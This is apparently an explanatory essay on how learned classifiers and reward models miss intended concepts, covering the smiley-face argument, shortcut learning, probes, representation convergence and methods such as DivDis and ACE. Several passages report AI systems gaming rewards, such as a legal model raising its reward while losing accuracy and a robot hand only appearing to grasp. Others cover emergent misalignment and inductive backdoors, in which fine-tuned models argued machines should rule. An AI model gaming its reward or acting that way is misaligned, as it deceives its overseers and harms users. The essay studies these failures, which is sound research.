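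Another common precaution is to keep the trained model close to the original. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that this would have done little to protect. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent, yet its KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers contained more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average.

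Gao and colleagues warned that a small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence. A search can even exploit a score without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case reported by Wahi (2026), in which an automatic change to a prompt raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

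### The most face-like face

In 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace published an essay questioning the main arguments that advanced AI would be catastrophic. One was that a machine could not learn human values from examples without missing something vital. Grace compared values with faces, which are also complicated and hard to define. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces generate new faces that look normal and lack nothing important.

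Critics replied that she should ask for the most face-like image possible, and predicted that it would not look human. Supporters answered that image generators don't work that way, because training makes their pictures resemble samples from a collection of photographs. Setting every number in a generator's latent code to zero produces its most central picture. For StyleGAN, a well-known generator, that picture is an ordinary human face.

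That observation is correct, but the central picture is the most typical one, and it need not score highest on any measure of being a face. Similarly, someone who wants an excellent essay isn't looking for the most typical one. The critics meant a system that searches for whatever a learned score ranks highest, as the robots did.

Sampling and maximising are two ends of a range. Aouad and colleagues also tested a method that multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βs), where s is the output's score and β here sets the strength of the search. When β is zero, the method samples, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring output. Suppose one picture in a million is a strange pattern that scores one point higher than any normal face, and the normal faces all score the same. The pattern makes up about 0.015 per cent of the output at β = 5 and 99.8 per cent at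 β = 20. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about the same network at different values of β.

Nguyen and colleagues' baseball and starfish patterns support the critics because they show what a strong search can find in an image classifier. But the patterns are not direct evidence about faces, and some of the critics admitted that they hadn't tried the experiment whose result they were predicting.

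StyleGAN, which learns to draw faces, is a generative adversarial network like the one Denton and colleagues used, so its training is a search for images that a classifier accepts. The search ends in normal faces because the classifier keeps training on the generator's latest pictures. Fu and colleagues used essentially the same solution for their simulated robots. Some critics predicted that the faces would become strange if the classifier stopped learning while the generator continued. The results from robots trained with a fixed classifier give some support to that prediction.

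Supporters also argued that nobody has to maximise only a score. Many image programs combine a generator, which keeps the output realistic, with a classifier, which steers it towards what the user wants. A planning system might similarly choose good plans from among realistic ones.

Critics accepted that this works for faces but thought it depends on the user wanting something typical. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. They argued that a powerful planning system would be in a similar position because its users would want results unlike anything that had happened before. Supporters replied that the generator could keep learning from its own plans, much as people learn to imagine unfamiliar futures.

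Having people judge the results directly wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, since a search can find weaknesses in human judgement. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Normal generated faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated category from examples, and against the claim that it will always miss some essential part. They are weak evidence about which input a classifier would score highest. If that input looked strange, that wouldn't show that the network had failed to learn what faces look like, but it would have mattered a great deal in Hibbard's first plan, because the machine's goals came from the recogniser.

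The remaining disagreement is about how hard a useful system has to search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses systems that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

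Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A humanoid robot with an untrained network would probably just fall over. Marklund and colleagues also proved that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as the gold scores were highest after a moderate search. Their proof assumes a fixed objective, so it doesn't rule out a safer outcome when a system's makers keep correcting it, as Singh and colleagues did with their robot arm.

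## Do larger and more broadly trained models learn concepts closer to human ones?

Most of the networks described so far were small by current standards and had learned one task from one collection of pictures. A model trained on billions of captioned pictures, or on much of the internet's text, also learns from drawings, statues and discussions of how a picture of a person differs from a person. This broader training might bring its concepts closer to human ones. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary objects, where people already agree on the categories.

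### Why different learners might agree

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of learner will arrive at similar categories because the world favours some categories over others. In an example from a 2023 summary and critique by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, a mouse is running from a cat. The mouse could not predict any effect from the movement of each hair on the cat, but it could from the cat's position and direction. A dog or a robot watching the cat would need much the same information and could ignore the same details.

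In symbols, let X be the complete physical state of the cat, Y the state of something at a distance from it, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary is a good abstraction if

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who knows the summary could predict Y hardly any better by learning the rest. The hypothesis holds that the world contains many such summaries, that they match categories people use, such as "tree" or "car", and that a wide range of learners will find them.

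Researchers could test this by simulating a physical system in detail, working out which information about one part helps predict distant parts, and checking whether that information fits into a short summary that people recognise. They could also train very different learners in the same environment and compare their internal representations. Erik and colleagues found mixed evidence in existing research. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits, and the chess program AlphaZero acquired concepts that human players use. But on one mathematical task, networks with the same design learned different representations, even when they saw the same examples in the same order.

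Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't determine which concept a smile detector will learn, because "upturned curve", "smiling face" and "contented person" could all be natural abstractions. Erik and colleagues mention a similar worry from another critic, Charlie Steiner, that there may be too many natural abstractions that are close to one another. The hypothesis would rule out most of the bizarre concepts in the counting argument, but a smiley face fits a sensible concept, "upturned curve".

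### Do networks become more alike as they grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, a claim they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In one of their tests, a vision model processes pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture and its caption, the researchers list the k items that each model places nearest to it, then measure the models' agreement by the average overlap between the two lists. The overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

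*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out that measures of this kind can rise without a real increase in similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. If two networks each represent n items with d random and unrelated features, their expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is about 0.09 for networks with 100 features and 0.5 for networks with 1,000. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

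To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If s is the original score and c is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

max(0, s − c) / (1 − c).

After this correction, the growth in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared, but the overlap between lists of neighbours remained. The models placed the same items close to one another, but at different distances.

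In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can itself remove a trend, because the chance level of a maximum over layers changes from one model to another. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When the researchers compared a fixed layer instead of the best one, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so a contrast between them is hard to interpret.

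Convergence between models would also be weaker evidence of human-like concepts than it sounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations, which multiply as models grow. For example, if cows on the internet mostly appear with grass, a vision model and a language model may both place cows near grass and agree for that reason. Researchers have to compare a model with people to find out whether its concepts resemble human ones.

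### Comparing models with people

One comparison uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96 per cent. ViT-22B, a very large network described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), reached 87 per cent, while most earlier vision models scored between 20 and 30 per cent.

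Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, obtained still higher scores by using three image generators as classifiers. For two of them, the researchers added random noise to a test picture and had the model reconstruct it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original as the model's answer. The third model, Parti, directly calculates how probable the picture is under each prompt.

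They also measured whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. If p is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and q is the share expected by chance, the error consistency is

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

Two observers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of pictures by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). A κ of 0.31 would mean they matched in this way on about 71 per cent. The table gives results from Jaini and colleagues, with accuracy and error consistency measured on 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

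| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, generative | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, generative | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| Parti, generative | 92 | 58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 80 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80 | 55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57 | 71 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with noise | 57 | 57 | 0.24 |
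| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78 | 43 | 0.18 |

The larger models clearly do better than ResNet-50, but a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on others. Noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21 to 78 per cent, but its accuracy fell and its mistakes became less like those of people. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training likewise increased a ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less human-like. The two CLIP rows use the same network, but its shape bias depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. High shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network sees as people do. Error consistency is harder to raise by accident, and even Imagen's was well below the consistency between people. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the newest systems.

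A preference for shape doesn't protect against the smiley face either. The drawing has the shape of a smile and almost nothing else, so a network that ignores skin and shading is more likely to accept it. Jaini and colleagues also gave image generators pictures in which people see a face that isn't there, such as a face in a rock, and the generators placed a face in the same position and pose as people do. This closely matches human vision, but for Hibbard's purpose, the machine must not count the rock as a face.

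Larger models also reproduced a gap in CelebA's smile labels, which mark men and women as smiling at different rates. "Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" describes a simple smile classifier trained on ViT-22B's internal representations of the dataset's celebrity photographs. The difference in how often it labelled men and women as smiling was about the same as with smaller models. The paper attributes this to the gap in the labels, which an accurate classifier reproduces. ViT-22B did make the classifier's accuracy more equal between men and women.

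Another approach is to train models directly to agree with people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They trained a model to imitate these choices, used it to simulate a much larger set, and adjusted existing vision models to fit the simulated choices. The adjusted models agreed better with people, including about broad groupings such as animals and tools, and performed better under distribution shift. The improvement means that large-scale training alone had not produced human-like categories.

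### Classifiers that have to model the whole picture

Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on enormous datasets, so their results don't show whether the data or the generative method is responsible. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li and colleagues) separates the two by training every model from scratch on the same examples. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, rather than the P(y | x) that a standard classifier learns. It then chooses the label that makes the input most probable, after allowing for how common each label is.

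The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary test examples and on a harder set. For Camelyon, the harder set is examples from the new hospital. For the satellite pictures, it is the worst-scoring region at a later date, and for the rest, it is the worst-scoring group. The middle column gives the best score on the harder set among standard training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

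| Benchmark | Standard: ordinary | Standard: harder | Best counter-method: harder | Generative: ordinary | Generative: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tumours) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

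The generative classifiers did best on all five harder sets. Their lead was very large on Waterbirds, but on CelebA they beat the best counter-method by only half a percentage point. On the online comments, they improved on the harder set but lost nearly 11 points on ordinary examples, which many companies would not accept.

Li and colleagues argue that a standard classifier soon gets most examples right by using the shortcut and then has little left to learn from them, while a generative classifier has to keep modelling the rest of the input. Their measurements fit this explanation. When they trained classifiers on online comments, the training signal from the majority of examples quickly vanished in the standard classifier but stayed about the same in the generative one. They also trained three models of identical design and size on the comments. The model that predicted only the label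 reached about 35 per cent accuracy on the worst group, as did the one that predicted both the text and the label. The model that predicted the text from the label reached 61.4 per cent.

We can solve a toy problem from the same work by hand if we assume unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation σ. The shortcut equals yB in 90 per cent of examples and −yB in the rest. Because the features are independent once the label is known, linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, weights each feature by the distance between its two class averages, divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's averages are 2 apart and its variance is σ², so its weight is 2/σ². The shortcut's averages are 1.6B apart and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is about 4.4/B.

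On a positive conflict example, where the shortcut is −B, the score is therefore

(2/σ²) × (core feature) − 4.4.

B cancels out, so making the shortcut larger doesn't make the classifier rely on it more, unlike in the earlier case with gradient descent. If σ is 0.15, the classifier is right whenever the core feature exceeds 0.05, which is practically always. If σ is 0.6, the core feature has to exceed 0.8, and the classifier gets only about 63 per cent of conflict examples right. Li and colleagues likewise found that the generative method, which favours whichever feature varies least within a class, lost its advantage when they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6.

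This preference helps when the core feature is the most consistent one. But on the faces marked HAPPY and SAD, the printed word always matches the label and looks nearly the same every time, while smiles vary from face to face, so a generative classifier might well give the word more weight than the smile.

For a smiley face, the classifier would compare how probable the drawing is as a smiling face and as a frowning one. Both probabilities would be tiny for a model trained only on photographs, but one would still be larger, and the curve of the mouth might determine which. These classifiers also need a lot of computation, since the image versions process each picture many times for every possible label.

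### One unit for a smile, a drawing and a word

CLIP learned by matching hundreds of millions of pictures with their captions, which often name the subject whether the picture is a drawing or a photograph. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found individual units in CLIP that responded to a particular emotion in many forms. A unit for happiness, for example, responded to smiling faces, drawings and pictures of words such as "joy".

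In CLIP, a smiley face and a photograph of a smiling person can activate the same unit. Whether this is an error depends on the task. It would help someone searching a picture library for cheerful images, but a machine whose reward depended on this unit's activity could obtain the reward by printing the word "joy".

A related problem is what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit responds to both smiles and drawings of smiles, it might represent smiles and respond to the drawings in error, or it might correctly represent "a smile or a drawing of one". We can't tell which from the unit's activity alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that analysing how a model uses its representations in a task may help decide, and this seems right for CLIP. Other units in CLIP respond differently to photographs and drawings, so a classifier built on the whole network could separate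 the two if its trainers supplied examples of both.

The mixture of pictures and words also causes errors. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A smiling face with SAD printed across it tests for the same kind of error. Broad training gave CLIP a shortcut, relying on written words, that a network trained on unlabelled faces would not have because it would not have learned what words mean.

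### Asking a language model about the smiley face

Some critics of *Magical Categories* have asked a language model the essay's question, whether a molecular smiley face is the kind of smile that matters to people. They report that its answer was no, as Yudkowsky wanted, and conclude that the essay was too pessimistic about what networks learn from data.

Others object that this proves little. Companies train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people would give a low rating to an answer that favoured covering the galaxy with smiley faces, so a model would answer correctly whatever it went on to do. The essay's critics reply that the model couldn't predict what people approve of unless it had learned where they draw the boundary. They argue that a network should be able to learn a category that the essay called unnatural.

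The reply seems correct but limited. A model must have learned something about the boundary to answer reliably, and the counting argument gave no reason to expect the model to learn the boundary.

The test differs from the original question in several ways. The network in the thought experiment received a picture and had learned only from labelled examples, whereas the language model receives a description, in which the words "molecular smiley face" already reveal that the object is not a person. The model has also learned from a great deal of writing about people and drawings, probably including the essay itself and the arguments about it, which have been public since 2008. A fairer test would use objects that nobody has written about, describe them without naming their category, and compare the model's answers with those of people who had not discussed the case.

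A correct answer also doesn't show which concept guides the system's actions. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the reward comes from a recogniser that is separate from the machine's knowledge. To test that part of the scenario, researchers would have to use the language model's judgement as the reward and have another program search for inputs that earn a high reward. Asking a single question involves no such search. A case on which almost everyone agrees doesn't test how the model handles cases like Terri Schiavo's, where people dispute the intended answer.

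### When the test for a concept learns a shortcut

Researchers often look for human concepts inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it can pick up a shortcut like any other classifier. So even if a probe can tell pictures with horses from pictures without them, the network may not represent horses, or the probe may not have found where it does.

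Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with 148 kinds of object and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each kind, the experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures that contained the object, such as a horse, and 50 that did not.
2. They ran this probe on further pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted.
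3. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from the original 50 pictures without horses. It never saw a horse.
4. They tested both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contained horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second probes 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So a probe can score well on horses after learning only from things that often accompany or resemble them. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions in the network's activity. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.62. For comparison, probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

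The similarity probably overstates how much the ordinary probes depend on shortcuts. The first probe selected the second one's positive examples, and both used the same negative examples, so some similarity was inevitable. A more direct test replaced the background of each picture with a random one. In a repeated set of experiments, ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent. Even the method that did best on the altered pictures, a method that used each object's outline in training, scored only 61 per cent. Artificial backgrounds may make any picture harder to classify, but a fall almost to chance suggests that the surroundings mattered a great deal. Probes for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture, perhaps to detect the sky.

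These results don't prove that the network lacked the concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues pushed the network's activity in the direction of the "dog" probe, the probability of dog breeds rose about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent they would expect for an irrelevant direction, so the probe had evidently found something related to dogs. ResNet-50 is also a small, old network, and the experiment would need repeating on current models. But even in a much larger model, an accurate probe for "smiling person" could be detecting portraits, parties or teeth, so its accuracy alone wouldn't show that the model had learned the intended concept.

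### Familiar objects with something changed

Broad knowledge can itself become a shortcut. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a three-striped sportswear logo or an extra leg to an animal. When they asked models that accept both pictures and text to count the stripes or legs, the models usually gave the normal number rather than the number shown.

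For nearly every picture of that logo on the internet, a model can give the right number of stripes just by recognising the brand. The altered logo is a conflict example because recognising the brand now leads to the wrong count. A network that had never seen the brand could not use this shortcut. Similarly, a model that recognises the *Mona Lisa* might describe her as smiling even in an edited copy where the corners of her mouth are turned down. The models in the study were among the best available in early 2025, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

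### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also learn more from a set of examples than their trainers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes gave harmful advice, or argued that machines should rule over people, in conversations unrelated to code.

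The examples fitted at least two concepts, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". To test whether the code itself caused the broader change, the researchers kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on this version did not show the broader change. The user now had a legitimate reason to want insecure code, so the examples no longer suggested a harmful purpose.

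Later that year, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then sometimes answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention. These experiments used models available by 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the newest ones.

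The example of the old bird names casts doubt on the hope that human-like concepts will solve the problem. "A person living in the nineteenth century" is a human concept that explains the names fairly well, and a model probably couldn't have learned it without reading a lot. A small network trained from scratch on the same list would probably have learned only the names.

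## Can a system be made to find the intended concept, or to ask which was meant?

A model may have learned the intended concept and still act on a different one that fits its training examples. Some researchers have therefore built systems that learn several such concepts and let a person choose between them. Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, published a direct test of this idea in 2022, using the faces marked HAPPY and SAD.

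### The HappyFaces test

The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* provides three sets of pictures. In the labelled set, the word always matches the expression. An unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word, and a validation set contains them in equal numbers. A program must use the labelled and unlabelled pictures to produce two classifiers, one that follows the expression and one that follows the word. It can then ask a person about a picture where the expression and word conflict, and keep the classifier that matches the answer.

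A program whose two classifiers learn the same feature has an average score of 75 per cent. If both follow the word, the one meant to classify words is right about every validation picture, and the one meant to classify expressions is right about only the half in which the word matches the face. Two classifiers that guessed whenever the word and face conflicted would get the same score, because each would be right about all the matching pictures and half of the others. Only a score above 75 per cent is evidence that the program has separated the two features.

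The test gets harder as the mix rate (the share of conflict examples among the unlabelled pictures) falls. Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and an average of 90.3 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Half of the validation pictures are conflict examples, so if the classifiers made no mistakes on the ordinary half, they got roughly 85 and 81 per cent of the conflict examples right.

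The company that built both the benchmark and the method reported those figures before it had published the method. It later named the method ACE, for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". Its co-founder Rebecca Gorman told Fortune (2023) that ACE was much better at avoiding spurious connections. According to *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), the method found concepts that people would recognise in several image and text datasets where the shortcut always matched the label. These results also come from the developers, and no independent group appears to have published a score for ACE on HappyFaces.

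One reader of the original announcement thought the test was about clustering, or sorting unlabelled items into groups by similarity. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups and use the labels to recognise two of them, the smiling HAPPY faces and the unsmiling SAD ones. It could then assign the other two groups in the two possible ways to get the two classifiers. The reader did not expect this crude version to win, but it shows how much having just two features simplifies the task.

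Another reader asked how to stop people from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the face and the other on the word. Aligned AI counts this as cheating because it relies on a person's knowledge of the features. In a third comment, a reader pointed out that anyone buying a safety product would want its engineers to use such knowledge. The company agreed, and said its method was meant to help those engineers when features unexpectedly stopped occurring together in use.

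### Training classifiers to disagree

Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, an algorithm from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. DivDis works as follows:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more heads. Each head is a final stage that gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to fit the labelled pictures.
3. At the same time, run the network on unlabelled pictures and add a penalty whenever one head's answers help to predict another's.
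4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

Steps 2 and 3 minimise the loss

Σ_i L_i + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y)).

Here L_i is head i's error on the labelled pictures, and ŷ_i is its answer on an unlabelled one. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which is zero when the answers are independent. The last term stops a head from giving almost every unlabelled picture the same label by comparing how often the head uses each label with an expected frequency p(y). λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two penalties.

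Lee and colleagues aimed to make the heads' answers independent of each other. Rewarding the heads for giving different answers would be simpler, but a classifier and its exact opposite differ on every picture while using the same feature.

If all four combinations of expression and word are equally common among the unlabelled HappyFaces pictures, this loss favours one head that follows the expression and another that follows the word. Their mutual information is zero, whereas two heads that both follow the word have one bit, the maximum.

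The other two concepts that fit the labels, "smiling and marked HAPPY" and "smiling or marked HAPPY", differ on exactly the same pictures as the expression and word classifiers, but their mutual information is 0.12 bits. The last term also penalizes them because they accept a quarter and three quarters of the pictures, respectively, instead of half. The loss is therefore lowest for the two classifiers that the test requires.

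This advantage depends on the mix rate. If smiles are as common as other expressions and the mix rate is r, the mutual information between expression and word is

1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) bits.

When 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures are conflict examples, the mutual information between expression and word is 0.53 bits, so DivDis penalises the correct pair of heads, one for expression and one for word. The heads can lower the penalty by also disagreeing about ordinary pictures, but this makes at least one of them less accurate. If every unlabelled picture is a conflict example, expression and word always give opposite answers, and the mutual information is again one bit.

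Experiments in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) fit this calculation. DivDis recovered both the intended rule and the shortcut when the unlabelled data were balanced, but it missed the intended rule when the shortcut was inversely correlated with the label. The ACE developers try to solve this with "selective disagreement", which encourages the heads to disagree confidently about some unlabelled pictures without forcing them to disagree about ordinary ones.

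Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every labelled bird appeared against its usual background. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Combining two networks trained in the ordinary way gave 34.8 per cent, and using extra labels to choose the better of two such networks gave 36.0 per cent. Both ordinary networks had presumably learned the background, so neither was a good choice.

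DivDis beat two other methods with only four extra labels, while they used 128. It scored above 75 per cent on Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit joined to a vehicle, where ordinary training did no better than guessing. On tumour images it reached 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of the other methods that used unlabelled images.

A person can also choose a head by looking at heat maps of the training pictures. In one example with a digit and a vehicle, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. This needs no new labels, but Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments are a reason to check the choice against at least one conflict example.

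### Using conflict examples that people have labelled

If the trainers have some labelled conflict examples, they can use them in training. Suppose 95 per cent of the faces carry the matching word. A classifier that follows the word is wrong 5 per cent of the time, while one that follows the expression might be wrong 7 per cent of the time because some smiles are hard to see. Ordinary training selects the word classifier because its average error is lower. But that classifier is wrong about every conflict example, while the expression classifier might be wrong about only 7 per cent of the conflict examples and 7 per cent of the other faces.

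Worst-group training, a method associated with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), therefore minimises

max_g E[loss | group g],

where each group g is one combination of label and shortcut. In this example it would choose the expression classifier. Someone has to record the group of every training picture, which for Waterbirds means the background as well as the bird. If the shortcut always matches the label, the conflict groups are empty and there is nothing for the method to give more weight to. Lee and colleagues found that on the digit-and-vehicle pictures it then did no better than guessing.

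Other methods try to find the difficult examples without group labels, often by training one network and then training another with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. But their designers have usually used group labels to choose the settings. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in per cent, that Lee and colleagues report for settings chosen by worst-group accuracy and for settings chosen by average accuracy.

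| Method | CelebA: settings chosen by average | CelebA: by worst group | Waterbirds: by average | Waterbirds: by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 55.0 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| JTT | 40.6 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 86.7 |
| LfF | 24.4 | 77.2 | 44.1 | 78.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 36.1 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 75.9 |

DivDis depended much less on this hidden help, and its score on Waterbirds fell only a little without it. On CelebA, it scored lowest of the four methods when all of them had the help and highest when none did, but its 55 per cent without help was still close to guessing.

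### Retraining only the last layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments suggested that a network that follows a shortcut may also have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds with networks pretrained on ImageNet. In the usual training set, about 5 per cent of the birds appear against the wrong background, and the smallest of the four groups has 56 pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent with this set and fell to 38.4 per cent when the researchers removed these conflict examples from training.

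They then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was about 94 per cent for both, close to the 94.7 per cent of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight when it was there.

The remedy is to keep the trained network and replace only its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. The researchers run a small, balanced set of pictures through the network, record the features that reach the last layer, and fit a new linear classifier to them. In the earlier two-number example, training gave the core feature a weight of 0.1 and the shortcut 0.3. Refitting those weights on a set where the shortcut is equally common with both labels changes them to 1 and 0.

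*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a separate test in which retraining the last layer raised accuracy on water birds pictured against land from 72.9 to 92.6 per cent. The results were less clear for skin lesions, where the shortcut was a patch visible in some photographs. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. That layer may simply have become more likely to answer "malignant" when there was no patch, and the paper questions whether retraining removes every unwanted feature.

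A new last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. Networks trained on ImageNet have seen many birds, which helps them on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues' networks, which had no such training, did far worse on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that joined a digit to a second image. Some of these networks got every conflict example in the worst group wrong, yet a new last layer could still recover the core feature. It failed to do so when the shortcut matched the label perfectly and the core feature was much harder to learn, as in telling cars from trucks.

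Retraining only the last layer requires fewer labelled conflict examples than training a whole network, but it still requires some. According to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), researchers usually refit the last layer on half of the validation set and use the other half, with its group labels, to choose the settings.

Trainers might have another model label the extra pictures. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels. In their theory, the strong model outperforms the weaker one, given enough labels, if conflict examples make up the same share of the data each model learns from. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear however many labels there are. Retraining the strong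 model on the examples it was most confident about helped in their experiments, but the labels still came from a weaker model with the original bias.

### Searching for situations that expose the wrong goal

The same problem arises when a program learns to act. In one environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), a simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

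Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100 and is worth one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible score, it may stop with this mouse. The researchers proved more generally that when situations that distinguish the two goals are rarer than the training's tolerance, ordinary training can return a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal.

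Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the mouse obtained. If V(π, θ) is the average score of policy π in maze θ, its regret there is

max_{π′} V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

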